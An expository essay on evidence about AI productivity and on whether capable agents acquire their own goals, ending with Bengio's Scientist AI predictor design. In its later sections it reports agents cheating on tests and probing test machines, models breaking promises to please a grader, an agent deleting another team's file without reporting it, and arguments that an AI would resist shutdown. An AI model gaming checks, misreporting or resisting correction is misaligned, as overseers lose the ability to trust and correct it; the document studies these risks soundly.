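Writers who take suggestions from the same model may each produce a better text while their texts become more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). About 300 people each wrote a story of roughly eight sentences. They were randomly assigned to work alone, to have the option of one starting idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

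Access to five ideas from GPT-4 raised stories' novelty ratings by about 8% and their usefulness ratings (for example, whether a publisher could develop the story) by about 9%. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the stories people wrote alone.

That trade is good for a writer selling one story, but a magazine that needs 20 different stories could end up worse off even though every contributor had improved. The experiment covered only very short stories and one way of getting help, so it can't show whether a novelist who works with a co-creative tool for months would lose variety too. It also had no stories that GPT-4 wrote alone, so it can't show how much the people added.

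### Experienced software developers

In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial was small and tested only the tools of that period, but it showed that workers can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

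METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

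METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers held back the work that AI would have helped with most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, a saving of 90%. Others refused to take part at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A participant in the first trial also wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

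*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used METR's data to estimate how the speedup would vary with the mix of tasks and developers. The overall speedup was about 6%, and the estimates for different mixes ranged from 5% to 25%. The author chose some assumptions to favor large speedups, so the top of the range is not a best guess.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. A trial that records only hours per task can't measure how much a person gets done by directing several agents at once.

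### Agents doing whole jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. CoinGeek reports that at launch Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47% of tasks and GPT-5 in 38.8%. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) list a score of 41.4% for the model on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, but no GDPval score.

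A second test gives a much lower estimate of what agents can do. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from freelancers, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as equally good. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83%, a difference of one project.

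GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Many GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require video, sound or 3D models, and the agent has to operate professional software to make them. In one project described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

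Part of the rise from 2.5% came from better test conditions rather than better models. For its July 2026 results, the center allowed up to 24 hours per project, added a second agent to criticize the work, and raised the budget from $30 to $50, or $150 for the expensive Claude Fable 5. Customers can make the same changes, so the gains are real.

The center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI. It tuned the AI judge to match the human pass rate on older AI models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. An agent that can't use 3D software well enough to build a 3D model may also be unable to inspect one. Firms therefore can't yet replace human reviewers of such work with a second AI.

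Projects that take people longer were no harder for the agents, whereas success on METR's software tasks falls as the human time rises. For example, an agent can finish digital artwork in minutes when it would take a person hours, but it may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. A time horizon measured on code is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs AI can do.

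In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. APEX-Agents, part of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, consists of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. For the *GDPx* test, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design and biology.

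| Test | Work | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 84.9% judged as good as a professional's or better | GPT-5.5 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Epoch's own tasks | Research and design | 65% of the grading criteria, on average | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 21.25% judged acceptable | Claude Opus 5.5 |
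| GDPx | 11 technical and professional fields | 12% at launch, November 2026 | Best model tested |

The scores are on different scales. A model that meets 65% of the criteria for a report may not produce a usable report 65% of the time, because one serious mistake can make a report useless. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported later in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on that test.

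A high score also wouldn't show that AI could do the whole occupation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already decided what the client needs and gathered the files. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to the client, which is how freelancers usually discover errors in the brief.

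### From a finished task to a firm's output

By Amdahl's law, faster coding does little for a firm's output if most of the time between choosing a feature and releasing it goes into other work, such as review. Dubach cites research that linked AI use to more frequent delivery and less stable software, conducted by DORA, a Google program that studies software teams. A trial that times developers only until they submit their code would measure the speed but not the later failures.

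Counts of code can instead make the gain look too large. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, stresses that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Using several standard economic models, Kwa estimated that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic accomplishes. The estimate assumes each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling.

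In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

The best evidence that small time savings can fail to raise wages comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. It covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about the agents that followed. It also didn't measure firms' output directly, and workers may have used the saved time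 to do better work or take longer breaks.

Some benefits of generative AI don't appear in firms' accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 Americans were receiving $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from it, meaning value beyond what they paid. Much of that could come from free help with a letter or a recipe, which makes people better off without raising any firm's output.

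### Assistance and delegation compared

Most of the gains that controlled studies have measured come from assistance, ranging from 14% more issues resolved per hour in customer support to about 1.7 times as many writing tasks. Tests of agents report how often they succeed, but a simple calculation can turn that into time saved. Suppose a person would need *H* hours for a job, an agent succeeds with probability *w*, and checking its work takes *R* hours. If the person redoes every failed job from the beginning, delegation saves on average

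*wH* − *R* hours.

For the median freelance project, with *w* = 0.2125, *H* = 11.5 and one hour of checking, delegation saves 1.4 hours. A worker could complete about 14% more projects, about the same gain as in the customer-support study. For a GDPval task, with *w* = 0.849, *H* = 7 and two hours of checking, delegation saves 3.9 hours, so the worker could complete about 2.3 times as many tasks. The checking times are guesses and the calculation leaves out the price of the AI, but it shows that delegation can save time even when agents usually fail, provided people can spot the failures quickly. It also shows that a good agent can still save time when a person checks every result.

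Researchers can compare assistance and delegation directly only if they measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that did this, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, or about 2.3 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10 points.

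In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. As in computer-assisted chess, the help improved people's performance, but the machine did better alone. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better and raise it when the person was better, perhaps because people who know a subject well can also tell when to ignore advice.

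The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. These creative tasks showed a small average gain over the better of the two, but they made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

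A later trial with GPT-4 found the same weakness in decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let a random half use the model. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians with their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Physicians often didn't adopt the better answer available to them. The researchers had prompted the model carefully when it worked alone, so part of its advantage may reflect their prompting skill.

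People can still improve on a stronger system, depending on how their answers are combined with the system's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. For example, if three diagnosticians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

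Combining several independent opinions costs more than getting one, so it is easier to justify for a serious illness than for an invoice. Physicians also make their own diagnoses under this approach, whereas in Goh's trial they decided whether to accept the AI's. Microsoft's October 2026 study did not test whether combining the physicians' answers with the system's would have beaten the system alone.

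## 2018 to 2026: whether capable agents acquire goals of their own

The productivity gains that researchers have measured came from systems doing tasks people gave them. Some writers nevertheless expect that an AI capable of long, difficult work will develop aims of its own. They often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate evidence.

There are three separate claims about agents and goals. The first is that an agent needs a goal, which is true of nearly all useful agents, but the user can supply it. The second is that training gives a model lasting tendencies that nobody chose, which it carries from one task to the next. The third and strongest is that a system can finish long tasks only if it wants outcomes for their own sake. The second claim could be true without the third, because a model could have unchosen tendencies that it doesn't need for its tasks, just as drivers pick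 up bad habits that don't help them drive.

### Instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions. Suppose the robot wins 90 games a day and its goal is to win as many games as possible. If its owner switches it off tonight, it loses the 90 wins it could expect tomorrow and every day after that, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't fear death. It would also win more games if it took over other computers to play on, or stopped people from giving it a different goal.

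Nick Bostrom extended the argument to almost any goal. He expected very different AIs to converge on staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable, because these instrumental goals help a system achieve so many others.

The conclusion is much weaker for bounded tasks. If the robot's goal is to win one game and stop, switching it off afterward doesn't interfere with that goal, though the robot would still have a reason to prevent a shutdown during the game. The argument also assumes that the system chooses its actions by their effect on some outcome, but doesn't explain why a capable AI would do so.

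### Whether coherent choices imply a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others tried to supply the missing step with a theorem about rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to trade a fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and ends up with the fruit it started with and $3 less.

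John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, *u*. It prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility,

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *x*₁, and so on. Developers will presumably train powerful AI until it stops wasting resources on trades like those with the fruit. On this argument, it will then behave like a utility maximizer and have Omohundro's reasons to resist shutdown.

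In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and let *h* be a complete history of the world. Define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if the robot twitches in *h* exactly as its program dictates, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximizes this function but never seeks resources or resists being switched off, so the theorem gives no way to tell a dangerous planner from a harmless machine.

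The theorem constrains behavior more if utility depends only on results such as money or games won, since a robot then can't get utility from twitching. But that assumes the AI has the kind of goal in dispute, and whether it does depends on how developers train it. Shah also thought people would have economic reasons to build goal-directed systems, so his reply rejects a supposed proof of the risk without ruling the risk out.

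### Long tasks and "wanting"

By 2023 language models could write essays and programs but didn't seem to want anything, and some people took this as evidence against predictions of agents with goals. In November of that year, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that models lacked wants for the same reason they failed at long projects.

Soares used "want" to describe behavior and made no claim about feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. Large projects bring constant surprises, and a system that changed its target after each surprise would rarely finish. Soares therefore thought it almost a tautology that AI would show more of this behavior as it got better at long tasks.

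He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the system may not pursue the target its developers trained it on. Evolution favored people who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for things like food and friendship, and people later invented birth control. An AI might similarly learn a jumble of aims that happened to produce high scores in training. If it had also learned to get around every obstacle, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

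Critics answered that a model's persistence can depend entirely on a request. The model could pursue whatever goal the prompt contains, overcome difficulties along the way, and drop the goal when the task ends. A calculator similarly gives the right sum for whatever numbers someone enters, but has no preference about what happens outside the calculation. Someone could still build a system around the model that pursues one outcome indefinitely, so a product could have lasting goals even if its model doesn't.

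The long runs on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes problem support part of each position. Soares was right that a system must keep steering toward a result to succeed at such tasks. But people assigned both goals, and the runs can't show whether the systems also had goals of their own.

### How training creates unchosen tendencies

Faulty rewards can produce strange behavior in very simple systems. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove the boat in circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

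An agent can also learn the wrong thing from an accurate reward. In a 2022 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the environments strongly influenced what the agents pursued.

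Unlike either of those programs, a language model can learn that a grader exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what would score well and acting on that. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides against faking a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

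### An experiment on who the model tries to please

A reward-seeking model can behave exactly like an obedient one, so to tell them apart researchers have to create situations where what the grader rewards conflicts with what everyone else wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. These versions had received no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that customers used.

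The team, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

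grader gap = (share using double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using double quotes when users prefer them).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also tested the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The average gap in the grader's favor across 14 coding tests rose during reinforcement learning. The model's preferences between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

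The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a more serious test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One version of the invented documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other version swapped the two preferences.

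| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate was close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty would score well. A test that involved falsifying reports to a regulator gave a similar pattern. In another example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a late version answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and shown a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones.

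The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average grader gap on a coding-style question rose to 86 points, from 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had separately judged that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

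The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might mean only that the invented documents needed more work. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

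### Which tendencies spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the premise that a tendency becomes more common if it leads to behavior that training rewards. The variety of training tasks may determine which tendencies increase most.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts. If every attempt takes place in the same environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward at most ten times. But a habit of working out what the grader checks could still earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

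Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law.

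Doing the task properly also works across environments. If every grader is accurate, an honest worker and a competent reward-seeker get the same score, so training favors neither. But if, say, 5% of graders accept faked results on tasks too hard to do properly, the reward-seeker scores higher in those environments, and training strengthens its habits. Varied training is therefore most likely to spread reward-seeking when some graders are faulty. Developers who want broadly useful agents need both variety and a very large number of graders.

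### How often agents cheat

Tests of finished products measure agents' behavior, which is easier to observe than their motives. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

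The range shows that capable models don't inevitably cheat often, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models. But Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it. That could reflect carelessness as easily as a desire for a high score.

Clearer instructions reduce cheating considerably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions than without them. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that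 ran the test.

Agents can also pick up a habit from other agents, rather than from training, and carry it over to new work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a third of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

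### Faulty signals or the beginnings of a goal

On the skeptical reading, this behavior comes from faulty training and instructions. Developers reward models for passing tests, so models learn to pass them, even by cheating. The large differences between models and between prompts fit this reading, because they suggest that developers can reduce cheating with better graders and clearer rules.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and question a plan that had become absurd, as people do. Language models instead continue whatever story their instructions began, so what looks like rebellion is a sign of their limited generality. This might explain why an agent pursues an assigned task ruthlessly, but it explains less well why the late o3 versions often set aside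 what people wanted in favor of what they thought a grader wanted.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, was much more worried when he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

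Christiano and the skeptics who blame faulty signals therefore largely agree about the cause, but they disagree about whether the problem will go away when developers correct the signals they know to be wrong. A capable reward-seeker would behave well wherever it expected someone to check, so a falling rate of cheating could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the model had learned to cheat only when it expected no one to check. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who tested it only under that belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

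*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents from leading companies also took unauthorized actions online during safety tests that year. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, argues that training could hardly have rewarded the specific actions in one such incident, so the model must have derived them from a more general pursuit of high scores. This inference is plausible, but an agent that had learned only to finish tasks by any means might have done the same.

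None of these results shows that a model has a long-term independent goal. An agent that wants a high score on today's task has no reason to seek power next year unless it also cares about later scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is natural for a model to learn, partly because it is simple and needs no elaborate plan. A model might instead seek approval as a means to some other end, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, and the o3 experiment can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. A more revealing test would offer a model influence over later tasks in exchange for a lower score now. If the model repeatedly accepted without being asked to, it would be showing a longer-term aim.

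### Required, or only a risk

Productive work requires assigned goals, and long tasks require a system to keep pursuing them when something goes wrong. Nothing AI has achieved so far shows that such work also requires independent goals. The tendencies that researchers have found usually make the work worse. In Kouremetis's tests without special instructions, models passed an average of 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and they had looked up many of the other solutions.

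Training for productive work risks producing independent goals, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. The version of o3 that answered 4 was already pursuing an outcome its user hadn't assigned, though only for one reply. Developers can look for such tendencies in saved versions of a model during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend, and repair the graders that encourage them. A more drastic option is to avoid training on results and build a predictor with no goals.

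## 2025 to 2026: Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build AI that knows as much as today's systems but skips the training that may give those systems goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model, which produces theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They suggested using it to help human scientists, to check AI agents' actions in advance, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

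The tool AI that Karnofsky described in 2011 would rank actions by how well they served a user's goal. Scientist AI would only report probabilities, such as a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on a given day. It would be extremely general, have almost no autonomy and pursue no goals.

Bengio and his coauthors trace unwanted goals to two sources, both of which the Scientist AI design tries to remove. A language model first learns to imitate text by people who had their own goals, and developers then reward it for results or for pleasing users. The tests on OpenAI's o3 gave some evidence that the second stage can teach a model to seek reward.

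### One question, from raw text to answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. Suppose a drug company wants to know whether a new compound, C, damages the liver.

The first stage, called contextualization, rewrites the training data so that every record is true. If a brochure reads "C is safe", the record becomes "the manufacturer's 2024 brochure stated that C is safe", which is true even if C is poisonous. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems can enter as plain facts, while nearly everything else enters as a claim that someone made.

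A thousand copies of the brochure make an ordinary language model more likely to write "C is safe". In the rewritten data, the copies are mostly evidence about who repeats the claim. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with posts claiming that the Earth is flat. The system would learn from them about the people who post such claims.

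The 2026 paper specifies what this rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Some cases would be hard to classify as fact or claim, such as a table of measurements in a journal. The table might be faked, so recording it as fact means trusting the laboratory, but recording every such table as a claim would leave the system few facts to check other claims against.

In the second stage, developers train a network called the Predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a starting estimate with all the data:

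*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*),

where *Q* is the Predictor's answer, *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question and *D* is the rewritten data.

Suppose 10% of similar compounds damage the liver. All makers of safe compounds call their product safe, and so do 80% of makers of harmful ones, so the brochure lowers the probability that C is harmful only from 10% to about 8%. A study then finds high liver enzymes in rats, a result seen with 80% of harmful compounds and 5% of safe ones. That raises the probability to 59%. No computer could do this calculation exactly for every possible statement, so the network learns to approximate it.

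A third component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to rate. It might propose that the liver turns C into a reactive byproduct. Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 70%, and gives liver damage a probability of 80% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The combined answer is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

The system would average over several such sets of statements, and a toxicologist could read them and dispute the 70%. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor can assign a low probability to a bad suggestion.

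Whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, such as "C is safe", the Explainer must also include the claim itself among its statements. The Predictor must then estimate whether C is safe, even if the data contain only opinions about C. But the network might learn to treat "C is safe" as meaning "experts would call C safe", and the two differ whenever the experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts explain scattered evidence more simply than opinions do. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or about what someone said.

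### When the system withholds an answer

Before releasing the 59%, ordinary code around the Predictor asks it for two more probabilities. One is the chance of some harm, defined in advance by the designers, if the system releases the answer. The other is the chance of the same harm if it releases nothing. If *h*₁ is the first and *h*₀ the second, the guardrail calculates the increase in log-odds,

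ln(*h*₁ / (1 − *h*₁)) − ln(*h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)),

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The estimates can take the user's earlier questions into account, so the same question may get an answer from one person and a refusal for another. The table uses invented probabilities of a poisoning and a threshold of 0.5.

| Person asking about C | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Result |
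|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug researcher | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.11 | Released |
| Someone who has just asked how to hide a taste in food | 0.5% | 2% | 1.40 | Withheld |
| Someone who already has the compound and a victim in mind | 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Released |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. When a harm is rare, log-odds respond mainly to proportional changes in its probability, so the guardrail blocks an answer that adds 1.5 percentage points of risk and releases one that adds 10. Designers could fix this with a lower threshold or a separate limit on the probability of harm. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, gives a simplified example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but the system withholds that number because releasing it has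 a 30% chance of causing harm.

The rule also assumes that not answering is safe. That is reasonable for a question about poison, but a doctor treating someone who has already swallowed C needs the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis. They also leave it to people to decide what counts as harm, and write that a definition of harm that could withstand heavy optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

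### Training that ignores consequences

If users at the drug company prefer good news, reinforcement learning from their ratings could teach a model to call C safe. The Predictor's training must instead be consequence-invariant, meaning it may not reward, penalize or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. It scores answers only on how well they fit a fixed set of data.

The rule also covers choices that developers make outside the training algorithm. For example, they aren't allowed to pick the saved version that users liked best. If C later turns out to harm patients, they can add that fact to the data for a future training run, but they can't use it to reward or punish the current Predictor. The rule would be hard for a business to follow, because companies normally keep the products that customers renew and drop the others.

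The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. If it predicts that regulators will ban drug C, investors may abandon the drug and make a ban more likely. The 2025 proposal was to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. Such answers are less useful to people who intend to act on them. In the 2026 version, the surrounding code searches for an answer that would still be accurate after people had read it.

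Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct once published. Publishing a 90% chance of a ban might cause enough panic to make 90% correct, while publishing a 20% chance would keep everyone calm and make 20% correct. Choosing between these forecasts means choosing which future to encourage. Bengio and colleagues assign that choice to code that people can read and audit, which keeps the Predictor neutral, although the system as a whole is not.

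They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If a reshuffling of possible futures leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, the training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart identically. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. Let *b*(*z*) be how far the forecast leans toward "up" when the number is at *z*. Swapping up and down changes nothing else about this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

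*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

A Predictor steering the number to 5 would have to lean upward at both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule. But one steering toward zero would lean down at 3 and up at −3, which the rule permits. The paper acknowledges that its definition excludes only goals that treat otherwise equivalent futures differently. The definition also applies to the training process, so a half-trained Predictor can still break the rule by accident.

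Ordinary pre-training already nearly meets the requirement, because predicting the next word of a fixed text doesn't reward a model for anything that happens afterward. The design departs more from current practice in using rewritten data and no reinforcement learning.

### The safety bound

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the Bayesian target, but a real one always falls short, and its errors could by chance be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. They group all possible Predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the target.

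Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

In the proof, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of those shares, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. For example, if one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply the share by a trillion, the bound is 1, which gives no protection.

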